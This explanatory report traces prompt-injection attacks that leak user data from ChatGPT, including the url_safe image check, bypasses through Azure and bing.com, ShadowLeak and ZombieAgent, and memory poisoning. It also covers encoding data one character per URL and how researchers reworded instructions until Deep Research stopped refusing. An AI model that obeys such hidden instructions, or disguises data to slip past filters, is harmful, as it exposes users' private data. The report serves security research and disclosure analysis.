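The new countermeasure was a check called url_safe. When a reply contained an image, ChatGPT's web page first sent the image's address to OpenAI's server, which returned "safe" or "unsafe". The page loaded the image only if the answer was "safe". Rehberger could watch this exchange in his browser, so he saw the answer for any address he tried, but not the reason for it.

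Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how he tested the check on the morning he discovered it. When he tried an address on his server that ended in someone's email address, the check correctly marked it unsafe. He then tried sending data one character at a time, using 36 images on his server, one for each letter and digit. A request for the image named "a" would stand for the letter *a*. Nine of the 36 images loaded, and he managed to send "hi" as two separate requests.

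An attacker could encode any text with only nine of the 36 characters, because pairs of them give 81 combinations. But the method was slow and conspicuous, requests could arrive out of order, and the browser might not request the same image twice because it kept copies of those it had already loaded. Rehberger's test covered only 36 similar addresses on one server, so it doesn't show what share of other addresses would have passed.

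Rehberger couldn't explain why the image named "a" was safe when "d", on the same server, was not. He guessed that OpenAI might be looking addresses up in the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine. He argued that "sharing the details of the validation check would also improve confidence in the mitigation", and he hoped that the check was not just another language model judging each address. This mattered to customers because a model's answer, unlike a fixed list's, might change with the wording of the address. The nine successes were consistent with either kind of check.

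There were also arguments for OpenAI's design. A policy like Bing Chat's would have blocked images from the rest of the web, which ChatGPT still sometimes displayed. Rehberger also pointed out that a central check would let OpenAI monitor attacks and notice patterns. But Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "half-baked" and expected attackers to get past it by hiding data in other parts of the address, such as the file name.

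### The apps without the check

The most serious gap in the new countermeasure was that only the ChatGPT website used it. Each version of ChatGPT had to request the check from OpenAI's server, and the iPhone app didn't, so it still loaded every image. Rehberger warned that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately and suggested doing it entirely on the server instead.

In 2024, OpenAI then released its macOS app without the check, as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* recounts. It had also given ChatGPT a memory, which stores facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. Rehberger showed in May that a malicious web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue. In June he sent a demonstration that combined the two flaws. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory,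 and from then on the macOS app sent his server everything the user typed and ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI closed the gap in both the macOS and iPhone apps in September 2024, nine months after Rehberger had described it on the iPhone. Unlike most fixes to ChatGPT, the macOS fix came as a numbered update that users could install. It stopped images from leaking data but did not stop web pages from planting memories.

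### Choosing among permitted addresses

ChatGPT's tool for opening web pages had its own restriction. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, found that ChatGPT would open an address that appeared in the user's message but not one it had to complete with the user's data. He inferred this by comparing requests that differed only in that respect.

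The restriction makes sense because an address the attacker wrote in advance cannot contain anything the attacker doesn't already know. But Schwartzman noticed that ChatGPT's choice among several such addresses can still reveal information. In his demonstration, the user pastes in a long piece of code containing a hidden instruction and six addresses, one for each age bracket. ChatGPT opens the address that matches the user's age, and the attacker learns the bracket from the server's log.

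One choice among *N* addresses reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 2.6 bits for six age brackets and 5.2 bits for 36 letters and digits. Successive choices can reveal more. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per message, and Schwartzman used a refinement of the method to send a postal code one digit at a time. He thought a better check could stop the refinement, but that the basic method would be harder to stop. He expected a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open any address a user supplied. The same idea worked against Claude two years later, in the leak that spelled out a user's name through alphabetical links.

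Schwartzman decided to publish after three organisations did not act on his report. OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd called it "non applicable". MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, found it interesting but would not issue an identifier because customers do not control a web application. IPA, the Japanese agency that handles vulnerability reports, said OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from acting.

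### Trusted domains

By the autumn of 2024, the original image attack no longer worked on the website or in the updated apps, so Rehberger looked for addresses that url_safe would approve. He needed a domain that OpenAI trusted, that would accept data as part of a request, and whose logs an outsider could read. ChatGPT would fetch new instructions from a page on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, but only Microsoft could read GitHub's server logs.

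Microsoft's cloud storage service, Azure Blob Storage, met all three conditions. Anyone can open an account, store a picture in it and see a log of each request for the picture, including any data added to the address. All the accounts share the domain windows.net, which url_safe approved, so OpenAI was in effect trusting every Azure customer.

Rehberger reported this and several other bypasses to OpenAI in early October 2024 and presented the research at the Black Hat Europe conference that December. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* lists his recommendations, which included having ChatGPT ask users before storing memories and preventing it from using its tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted material.

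Some of the bypasses still worked the following summer. Rehberger asked OpenAI several times about a fix but received no update before he published again. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates that post to August 1, 2025. In the new demonstration, a malicious document made ChatGPT send its record of the user's recent conversations to an Azure account. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* identifies a second trusted domain with readable logs, apache.org, and calls on OpenAI to tighten the list and publish it. Rehberger named the domains but withheld the text of the attack until OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

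That August, another team used the same storage service to steal API keys, which are passwords for software, from a Google Drive connected to ChatGPT. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that url_safe rejected the team's first choice of server but approved an Azure address. OpenAI quickly patched the attack that Zenity demonstrated, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. OpenAI had known about the Azure route since Rehberger's report ten months earlier.

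### Tenable's reports

In late 2024, the security company Tenable found another trusted domain, bing.com, whose addresses the url_safe check always approved. Links in Bing's search results go to a bing.com address that redirects the browser to the listed site. An attacker could therefore get a website listed on Bing and use its bing.com link to load an image from that site.

An attacker cannot add data to these links, because Bing sets them in advance. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes getting around this by listing a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a word by loading the links in order. Rehberger had tried much the same trick on the day url_safe appeared, but only nine of his 36 addresses passed, whereas the Bing links covered every letter.

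Microsoft's policy for Bing Chat also allowed images from www.bing.com. But browsers apply a content security policy to redirects as well, so they would block an image if its link redirected to a server outside the allowed list. OpenAI's check apparently applied only to the initial address.

Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on December 10, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. Tenable asked for an update six times between then and March 4, 2025. The log in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* contains no substantive reply, and Tenable published the bypass while it was still unfixed.

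Two more reports from late December, one on planted memories and the other on manipulated search results, went much the same way. When Tenable asked for a security contact, OpenAI's support staff directed it to Bugcrowd and eventually told it that the bounty programme was the only way to get help. Tenable replied that it could not use the platform, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. The advisory doesn't give a reason, but Tenable would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish a report submitted through Bugcrowd. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that the email address was the right one after all. Tenable released both advisories without a fix. *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) appeared on March 24, 91 days after Tenable first asked for a contact.

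### A fix for 1% of users

Tenable's next report led to a much livelier exchange. ChatGPT allowed a link to contain a ready-made question, which it submitted as soon as the user clicked. An attacker could use such a link to make ChatGPT read a malicious page immediately. Tenable reported this on April 15, 2025, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) records what happened next:

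| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 22 | OpenAI introduces a fix for 1% of users |
| April 30 | OpenAI says that all users now have the fix |
| May 6 | Tenable finds that the attack still works |
| May 8 | OpenAI asks Tenable for ideas, and Tenable suggests some |
| June 7 | OpenAI is still working on a fix |
| July 10 | Tenable reminds OpenAI that it will publish on July 14 |
| July 11 | OpenAI replies that it has improved url_safe and restricted automatic submission |

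The gradual rollout would have made an early retest almost worthless. If OpenAI chose the accounts at random, a researcher with one account had a 99% chance of still lacking the fix on April 22. Even with a hundred accounts, the chance that none had it was about 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A successful attack that day would therefore not have been evidence that the fix was weak, but the same result on May 6 meant that the fix had failed. Tenable could distinguish the two cases because it knew from OpenAI when each stage began. OpenAI could share those dates without revealing how the fix worked.

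OpenAI's final answer described one change in much more detail than the other. The restriction on automatic submission relies on a standard browser signal that shows whether a request came from another site. An outsider can test it by putting a harmless question in a link on another website and seeing whether ChatGPT submits it. For the other change, Tenable's advisory says only that OpenAI "improved the behavior" of the link check. The reply arrived three days before Tenable's deadline, which was 90 days after the report. The deadline may have prompted the reply, since Tenable's earlier requests for updates had no deadline in the log and got much less response.

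### Did the secret rule slow researchers down?

Rehberger found a partial bypass of url_safe in one morning without knowing the rule. By the end of 2024, he and Tenable had each found a way to send data through domains that OpenAI trusted. Tenable says it learned of his talk only after sending its own report, and it used a different domain, so the two discoveries appear independent. Zenity's later success is weaker evidence of independent discovery because the team knew some of Rehberger's work, and he had already shown the Azure route in public.

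These cases suggest that secrecy was a modest obstacle at best. They don't show how much it slowed researchers, because a report's date shows only when the researcher finished. Rehberger might have found the Azure route in minutes with a published list, but his search without one could have taken an afternoon or several weeks.

The secrecy was also incomplete because OpenAI hid its rule but let anyone see whether a particular address passed. A researcher could therefore try well-known domains until one passed. Tenable used experiments to infer several of the factors involved, including the domain, any data attached to the address and the preceding conversation. The rule might have held up longer if OpenAI had hidden the results too.

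A published rule would not necessarily have been stronger. Google and Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, both used content security policies that anyone could read, and neither vendor noticed the weakness in its own policy in time. Rehberger and two colleagues got past the policy of Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, by running code on a Google domain that the policy trusted. A similar mistake appeared in Superhuman in January 2026. Willison explains that its policy allowed images from docs.google.com, where attackers can create a Google Form that stores whatever data it receives.

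Publishing a list of safe domains mainly makes such a mistake quicker to find. Anyone who has used Azure would probably have been suspicious of windows.net on the list. An attacker could have noticed it just as easily, so OpenAI had a reason to keep the list private while it worked on a fix. But OpenAI knew about the problem from October 2024, and the audience at Black Hat knew from December. After that, secrecy mostly kept the information from customers who didn't follow security conferences, while the bypass stayed open for months.

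The effect of secrecy on attackers is harder to determine. None of these researchers describes a real theft through the image leak, but an attacker who succeeded would have had good reason to keep quiet. The published cases are also a biased sample, because people who try to get past a check and fail rarely write about it. Perhaps many attackers gave up when url_safe rejected their servers, in which case the check protected users even though experts could bypass it. OpenAI could investigate this better than anyone, since ChatGPT sent the addresses to the company's server for approval.

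### The stricter check of August 2025

Before publishing on August 1, 2025, Rehberger noticed that the url_safe exchange no longer appeared in the browser. Outsiders could still see whether an image loaded, but they could no longer read OpenAI's answer directly. Around the same time, OpenAI made the check stricter. Rehberger later wrote that this change stopped the attacks he had presented at Black Hat and in his August series.

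It is less clear when the Bing route closed. In November 2025, Tenable reported that several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5, including one that used the url_safe bypass to leak private data. Tenable did not say when it ran the tests, so they may have preceded the stricter check. Rehberger believed that attackers could still spell out data to some extent, using one permitted address per letter, but with more effort than before. For about five months, until OpenAI published its rule in January 2026, outsiders could see that many of the old attacks failed but had no official explanation.

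## ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: two reports to OpenAI through Bugcrowd

OpenAI's url_safe check applied to images that ChatGPT displayed in a user's browser. In June 2025 the security company Radware reported an attack it called ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT sent data directly from OpenAI's servers, without needing an image or a browser. OpenAI fixed it that August without explaining how. Radware published the attack on September 18 and eight days later reported another, ZombieAgent, which got past the rule that OpenAI seemed to have introduced.

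### A leak from OpenAI's own servers

ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads web pages and documents for five to thirty minutes before writing a report. Users can also connect it to their own accounts, such as Gmail or GitHub. Suppose Maria Lopez asks it to go through the day's emails and gather everything about a new employee. One email, sent by an attacker, contains instructions in white text on a white background. They tell Deep Research to find the employee's name and home address in the inbox and to open a page on the attacker's server, with both details in the web address. Deep Research opens the page while it works, and Maria sees nothing unusual. Radware calls this a "zero-click" attack because she doesn't have to open the email.

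In the image leak, Maria's browser made the request, so her employer could have logged or blocked it with web monitoring tools. ShadowLeak's request went from OpenAI's data centre to the attacker's server and never crossed the employer's network. The attacker could also choose any destination, because url_safe restricted the servers from which ChatGPT could load an image, but Radware "observed no comparable restrictions" on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

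Customers could do little about this themselves except disconnect their email. Radware suggested stripping invisible text from emails before the assistant reads them, but considered this much less effective than monitoring what the assistant does. An attacker can also put the instructions in visible text, such as the small print at the end of a long email, where few people would read them.

A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone use the flaw in a real attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because Radware could not see other people's requests leaving OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI was in a much better position to check.

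### From refusals to a 100% success rate

Radware's researchers failed several times before the attack worked. They first hid a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and Deep Research refused. They then presented the instruction as a request from the user, but the agent detected the inconsistency and refused again. Further rewording didn't help.

The agent had treated the researchers' web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers asked the agent about its abilities and identified the internal tool that fetches pages. They could also read parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them work out what was blocking each attempt. When they told the agent to use the tool, it sometimes tried, but the request often failed. Telling it to keep trying improved the results, though it sometimes opened the address without the data.

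The last obstacle was that the agent would not put raw personal data in an address. The researchers got past this by having the model encode the data first, so it looked like a meaningless string of characters. According to Radware, the software carrying out the request then detected nothing sensitive. If so, OpenAI had at least two layers of protection, and the researchers had to deceive the model to get past one and disguise the data to get past the other.

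Radware reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" but doesn't give the number of tests. If all *n* tests succeeded, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/*n*), by the same reasoning as the earlier formula for a run of failures. That is 74% for ten tests and 86% for twenty. Even at 74%, the attack would be dangerous, and a fix would be easy to notice, because without one, five failures in a row would happen only about 0.1% of the time (0.26^5 ≈ 0.001).

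In a separate advisory, Radware wrote that a simple instruction with a plain address worked roughly half the time, and that adding urgency and a more official-looking address raised the success rate considerably. The simple version would have been borderline under the 50% threshold of OpenAI's later safety programme. A researcher who gave up after the first few refusals might have concluded that Deep Research was safe.

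### Fixed in August, closed in September

Radware submitted its report through Bugcrowd on June 18, 2025. Bugcrowd passed it to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. Radware's timeline for early August reads: "The vulnerability is fixed. No communication to us." OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on September 3, 77 days after the report. Radware published on September 18, after 92 days, close to OpenAI's 90-day target for authorising publication.

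Accounts of the August fix differ somewhat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw silently. The Record writes that OpenAI "said the vulnerability was fixed" by early August, which is hard to reconcile with Radware's timeline unless OpenAI supplied that date later. Radware's press release (2025) is more diplomatic than its technical article. It commends OpenAI's collaboration and says OpenAI notified Radware of the fix on September 3. By Radware's account, then, OpenAI fixed the flaw about a month before telling Radware. Radware doesn't explain how it knew the fix dated from early August. It may have noticed that its attack had stopped working, or OpenAI may have told it in September.

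While the report was open, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, another product that could read email. At the launch in mid-July, chief executive Sam Altman warned that a malicious email could cause the model to leak data. The German news site heise criticised him for not mentioning that OpenAI already knew of a specific attack. This criticism is only partly fair. Announcing that a working attack existed would have encouraged others to look for it before OpenAI had a fix, and Altman's general warning was enough to help users decide whether to connect their email to the new product. But people who had already connected Gmail to Deep Research needed the same warning, and they could easily have missed it in an announcement about a different product.

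When Radware published its findings, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the report had come through the bounty programme. The spokesperson said the company takes steps to reduce malicious use, is "continually improving safeguards to make our models more robust" against exploits such as prompt injection, and welcomes researchers' help.

Customers could not judge the fix from this statement, which would be true whether OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such instructions, filtered incoming emails or restricted the web addresses that Deep Research could open. OpenAI also did not say whether the change covered Google Drive, Outlook and the other connected services that Radware believed were vulnerable, or whether it had searched its own records for thefts. The phrase about more robust models might suggest additional training, but Radware later found signs of a restriction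 on web addresses.

By then, Radware had published the full text of one attack email and noted that many variations would have worked before the fix. This was fairly safe if the fix was sound, but readers had no description of the fix to compare with the attack.

### The rule that Radware inferred

Radware confirmed that its original attack no longer worked, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, but told the publication that "a fairly large threat surface" remained undiscovered. It submitted the ZombieAgent report on September 26.

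Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the new countermeasure as a ban on modifying web addresses. ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as supplied, even when explicitly told to add something to it. Radware presents the ban as OpenAI's response to attacks like ShadowLeak but doesn't cite an explanation from OpenAI. Radware probably inferred the ban from ChatGPT's behaviour, and OpenAI may have made other changes that Radware didn't notice.

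Such a rule would stop the original ShadowLeak attack, which required the agent to write an employee's details into the address. ChatGPT's browsing tool already had a similar restriction when Schwartzman tested it in 2024, but Deep Research apparently lacked an effective one in June 2025, much as the iPhone app had lacked url_safe.

Radware got around the rule by supplying a prepared address for each letter and digit, and another for the space. ChatGPT could then spell out private data by opening the addresses in sequence. It never changed an address, so it complied with the rule. The method sends only one character per request, but Radware again reported a 100% success rate.

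By then, Rehberger, Schwartzman and Tenable had each sent information by choosing among fixed addresses, and Schwartzman and Tenable had reported their versions to OpenAI. The company therefore had good reason to test the new rule against this kind of bypass before relying on it. Perhaps it did, and decided to release an incomplete fix quickly while it worked on a better one. That would have been reasonable, since even an incomplete rule made theft slower, but Radware could not tell from the status "resolved" that more work remained.

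ZombieAgent also affected more of ChatGPT than ShadowLeak had. It worked in normal conversations, whenever the user's request required ChatGPT to read Gmail. Radware (2026) said in its press release that ZombieAgent affected all ChatGPT models. An attacker could also hide the instructions in a file and wait for the user to share it with ChatGPT. Radware made the attack work with images in the user's browser too, but found this version less reliable and easier to block. That seems consistent with the stricter url_safe check of August 2025.

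### Memory and connectors in the wrong order

An attacker who wants to keep collecting data can try to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, as Rehberger did in 2024. Radware found two restrictions that OpenAI had introduced against this. If ChatGPT used a connector, which is a link to an outside service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat. It also could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory.

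The first restriction makes sense because an email from a stranger should not be able to change what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after Gmail, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use Gmail.

To exploit this, the researchers put instructions in a file. When the user shared the file, ChatGPT stored two new rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The web addresses for the leak were in the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory did not apply. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in new chats.

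The attack was possible because outside material could still plant memories in ChatGPT, a weakness OpenAI had left open when it fixed the macOS app a year earlier. If ChatGPT had asked before storing a memory, as Rehberger had recommended, Maria could have noticed an odd rule about reading a stranger's email.

Planted memories can do harm even if no data leaks. Radware altered a user's stored medical history and showed that ChatGPT could then give misleading medical advice. Restricting web addresses cannot prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to receive any data.

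Radware also demonstrated a way to spread the attack. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same hidden instructions to those addresses. Radware's press release calls this "worm-like", after computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to another. The method in the technical article depends on ChatGPT leaking the addresses, so a fix that stopped the leak would also stop the spread. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), an advisory for businesses, suggests that a compromised agent could send the emails itself, but the technical article doesn't describe a test of that.

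### Eleven weeks to the second fix

Radware recorded most of the steps in the second report to the minute:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | Radware submits the report, and Bugcrowd asks for more details within two hours |
| September 27 | Radware provides the details |
| September 29 | Radware adds an improved version and reports a 100% success rate |
| September 30 | Bugcrowd reproduces the attack and forwards the report to OpenAI |
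| October 28 | Bugcrowd contacts OpenAI again after Radware asks its support staff about the report |
| December 16 | OpenAI fixes the flaw |
| January 8, 2026 | Radware publishes |

Bugcrowd finished its triage in four days, including the time Radware took to answer its questions. The report then spent 77 days with OpenAI. Radware's timeline lists no news for the first four weeks, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again only because Radware had asked. The timeline lists no reply from OpenAI before the fix. By contrast, OpenAI had told Tenable about each stage of a fix that spring.

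OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent 81 days after the report was submitted, compared with six or seven weeks for ShadowLeak. ZombieAgent was probably harder to fix. OpenAI could stop ShadowLeak by preventing ChatGPT from changing an address, but ZombieAgent used addresses exactly as the attacker had supplied them, so OpenAI had to block those addresses while still letting ChatGPT open useful links in a user's email. This may explain the long wait for a fix, but not why Radware heard nothing, since OpenAI could have confirmed that work was under way without describing it.

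TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the full release of connectors, the feature that exposed users to the attack, to December 2025. The fix came the same month, but it isn't clear whether it preceded the release.

Radware gave the date of the second fix but, as TechRadar pointed out, did not explain how OpenAI made it. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* also place the fix in mid-December and include no explanation from OpenAI. The company could have limited the number of addresses that ChatGPT opens in one reply, which would still let an attacker steal a short password over several conversations. Or it could have stopped ChatGPT from opening addresses found in emails, which might leave shared files as a way in.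 Customers would need to know which approach OpenAI chose, and whether it also changed the rules for memory.

Later in January, OpenAI published a rule for opening links. Radware's article appeared before that and offers no evidence that the December fix was part of the rule. The article also doesn't mention a retest after December 16.

### What Radware sells

Radware sells security products, and it used both attacks to promote a new one. In the ShadowLeak article, it invited readers to join a private beta of a product for protecting AI agents. On February 3, 2026, 26 days after publishing ZombieAgent, Radware (2026) launched the product and presented the attack as an example of why customers needed it. In the same announcement, it quoted a forecast that companies would spend $51.3 billion on AI security that year. By July, Radware (2026) was adding compliance reports and protection for AI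 agents on developers' own computers.

The company therefore had a financial reason to emphasise the danger and to question the vendors' own protections. Its ZombieAgent advisory described those protections as "largely rule-based and reactive" and recommended monitoring the behaviour of agents, as its own product does. Its press release referred to a blind spot that "attackers are already exploiting", but the technical article describes no real theft. It's also uncertain how much the product would have helped against these attacks. Radware stresses that customers cannot see what ChatGPT does on OpenAI's servers, and the launch announcement names Microsoft 365 Copilot and AWS Bedrock among the supported services but not ChatGPT.

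None of this gives much reason to doubt that the attacks worked. OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak and marked it as resolved, and according to Radware's timeline, Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent before forwarding it. The evidence about OpenAI's first fix is weaker. The published account of it, Infosecurity Magazine's description of a ban on modifying addresses, comes from Radware, which sells an alternative. The bypass makes that account plausible, though, because Radware would not have needed to prepare an address for each character if ChatGPT could still add data to one.

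### Could OpenAI have found the gap before closing the report?

If OpenAI had told Radware in early August that ChatGPT would now open addresses only exactly as supplied, the researchers would probably have recognised the weakness quickly. Others had already published ways to send information through fixed addresses. Radware could then have reported the bypass up to eight weeks earlier, though the gain might have been smaller because the researchers would still have needed time to build a reliable attack. Unless OpenAI had worked faster on the second fix, users would have remained exposed for about another eleven weeks.

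OpenAI would have risked little by giving Radware this explanation privately. The researchers already had a working attack and had kept it confidential, as the programme required. They also worked out the rule without help, as an attacker could have done. Anyone can give ChatGPT a harmless address on their own server, ask it to add a word to that address, and check the server's log to see what ChatGPT requested.

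Publishing the explanation in August would have been riskier, because OpenAI may not have had a better fix ready and the explanation would have reached people who had never thought of testing the rule. Customers would have learned that the fix covered only some leaks, but their only sure protection would have been to disconnect their accounts.

A standard Bugcrowd retest would not have exposed the gap, because it covers only the original attack, which Radware had already found no longer worked. Even three hundred failed attempts with the original email would not have shown whether ZombieAgent worked, and it succeeded every time in Radware's tests.

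A broader retest would have had a much better chance of finding the bypass. OpenAI could have deployed the August fix immediately, to give users whatever protection it offered, and asked Radware to try variants before closing the report. There was time, because about a month passed between the fix and the change of status on September 3. Radware's researchers found the bypass within eight weeks of the fix without an invitation or, as far as their account shows, a description of the rule. With both, they might well have found it within that month, though another team could have spent the time on new wordings of the old attack and missed it.

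OpenAI would also have needed to pay properly for retesting. A bypass of a resolved flaw can earn its own reward, so a researcher who finds one during a poorly paid retest has a reason to withhold it until the vendor closes the original report. There is no sign that Radware did this, but a programme could remove the incentive by paying as much for a bypass found before closure as for one found later.

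## OpenAI publishes its rule for opening links, January 2026

On January 28, 2026, twenty days after Radware published ZombieAgent, OpenAI explained how ChatGPT decides whether to open a link. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a short post by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, describes the rule for general readers and links to a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Researchers had spent two years inferring parts of OpenAI's link checks from ChatGPT's behaviour, and could now compare that behaviour with a written description.

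### Only addresses that are already public

OpenAI wants to prevent leaks like the one in the Maria Lopez example, in which the assistant requests an address that contains private data. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it, so ChatGPT can open an address on its own only if a crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that explores the web as a search engine does, recording the addresses it finds on public pages, and it has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT either tries a different website or warns Maria that the link isn't verified and may include information from her conversation. The warning displays the address and lets her open it anyway.

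An address ending in "/hello/maria-lopez" on the attacker's server would normally fail this check, but the server's home page might pass. OpenAI can apply the rule without deciding whether the server's owner is honest.

The rule is also stricter than the ban on modifying addresses that Radware inferred in the autumn of 2025, because it requires the crawler to have found an address on the open web first. A news report from January 2026, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, explains that OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent by limiting links in emails to those in a well-known public index or supplied by the user, so OpenAI was probably using some form of the rule before publishing it.

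The rule will sometimes block harmless links. The link in an invitation to a shared document often contains a long code unique to the recipient, so a public crawler should never have encountered it. ChatGPT would have to treat the link as unverified even if Maria's colleague sent it.

### Why OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites

OpenAI gives two reasons for rejecting a simpler rule that would let ChatGPT open links only to well-known websites. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's server. The bypass Tenable found through bing.com worked this way. Second, people visit far more sites than any such list could include, so they would see frequent false alarms and might learn to click through the warnings without reading them.

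A vendor could deal with redirects by checking every address along the way. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found in *Silent Egress* that lists of permitted domains and checks on redirects were considerably more effective than defences in the model's instructions. They ran 480 tests on an agent using a small open model, with web pages whose titles or descriptions contained instructions to send private data to an outside server. The agent sent the data about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful leaks. These results support OpenAI's decision to restrict the requests themselves, though a larger model might have followed the instructions less often.

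But checking redirects would not have stopped Rehberger's Azure bypass, because the attacker's storage account was on a trusted domain. Exact matching stops it because the crawler would not have seen an Azure address with Maria's data added. It also makes redirects less dangerous. A server that redirects ChatGPT can pass on only information from the request, and a request for a public address reveals little more than that ChatGPT opened it.

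Lan and colleagues also tested an attack that splits a secret across several requests. Splitting it reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73% and got past simple filters that inspect each request separately. OpenAI's published rule also judges each address separately, which leaves a similar gap.

### What OpenAI guarantees

OpenAI guarantees only that the safeguards prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. It describes the rule as one layer of protection alongside training, monitoring and other controls.

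Read strictly, the guarantee covers only leaks "through the URL itself," so it could hold even if ChatGPT revealed Maria's name by opening one public page for each letter. None of the addresses would contain her name, but the attacker would learn it from which pages ChatGPT opened.

According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper highlights the trick of using one address per letter, which Rehberger had described in 2023. But the post for general readers leaves this trick out of its list of things the rule doesn't protect against. A customer who read only the post could easily conclude that ChatGPT can no longer send data to an attacker without showing a warning.

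### How much the choice of pages can reveal

Suppose an attacker has a website with 36 pages that the crawler has already recorded. Hidden instructions assign a different letter or digit to each page, and ChatGPT spells "marialopez" by opening the matching pages in order, making ten requests that all comply with the rule.

As in Schwartzman's attack with six age brackets, one choice among *N* addresses carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A string of *L* letters and digits can contain up to *L* × log₂ 36 bits, so the attacker needs

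*L* × log₂ 36 / log₂ *N*

requests, rounded up. For ten characters, the string contains 51.7 bits.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests for ten characters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 52 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 1,296 | 10.3 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 5 |
| 46,656 | 15.5 | 4 |

Adding pages helps the attacker less and less. With 1,296 pages there is one for every pair of characters, which halves the number of requests. Increasing the number of pages to 4,096 doesn't save another request.

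An attacker with 4,096 pages would do better to have each page stand for a whole name or diagnosis than to spell out the data. Each page could stand for a common first name in the first request and a common surname in the second, so "Maria Lopez" would take two requests. If the pages stood for medical diagnoses, a single request could reveal the one in Maria's medical letter. The small number of bits is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it can be enough to reveal some very sensitive facts.

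Rehberger points out that anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has the 36 indexed addresses needed, and that an attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands. Someone starting with a new website would have to publish the pages and wait for the crawler, so the attack would take longer to prepare than ZombieAgent did.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may choose the wrong page. Liang, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) for a related attack, in which a web page offers several links on different subjects and the agent follows the one most relevant to its user's question. With four links, the researchers correctly identified the subject of the question in 93.8% of the tests that produced a request. With sixteen, accuracy fell to 50%. If the wrong choices were spread evenly over the other links, a request carried about 1.6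 bits of information with four links and only about 1.0 with sixteen.

An attacker who tells the agent exactly which page stands for which letter can expect fewer mistakes, as Radware's results with ZombieAgent suggest.

### Caching and a ban on repeat visits

Rehberger suggested two ways to make the remaining leak harder to exploit. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and use it instead of requesting the page again, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. In either case, the attacker's server would receive only the first request for each page. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either.

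For a short name, the effect would be small. The letter *a* appears twice in "marialopez", so the attacker would receive "marilopez" and could probably guess the missing letter. To avoid this loss, the attacker could prepare a separate set of 36 pages for each position in the name. That would take 360 pages but still only ten requests. Because each page would stand for both a letter and its position, the attacker could also reconstruct the name if the requests arrived out of order.

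Even with the original 36 pages, a more efficient code would lose little. Each visit removes one page from the choices that remain, so ten requests carry

log₂(36 × 35 × … × 27) ≈ 49.7 bits,

compared with 51.7 if ChatGPT can revisit pages.

The ban would be more effective against longer texts. Once ChatGPT has opened all 36 pages, it has none left to choose from. The order of the visits can carry at most log₂(36!) bits, or about 138, enough for roughly 27 characters. An attacker who wanted a whole paragraph would need many more pages or several sessions.

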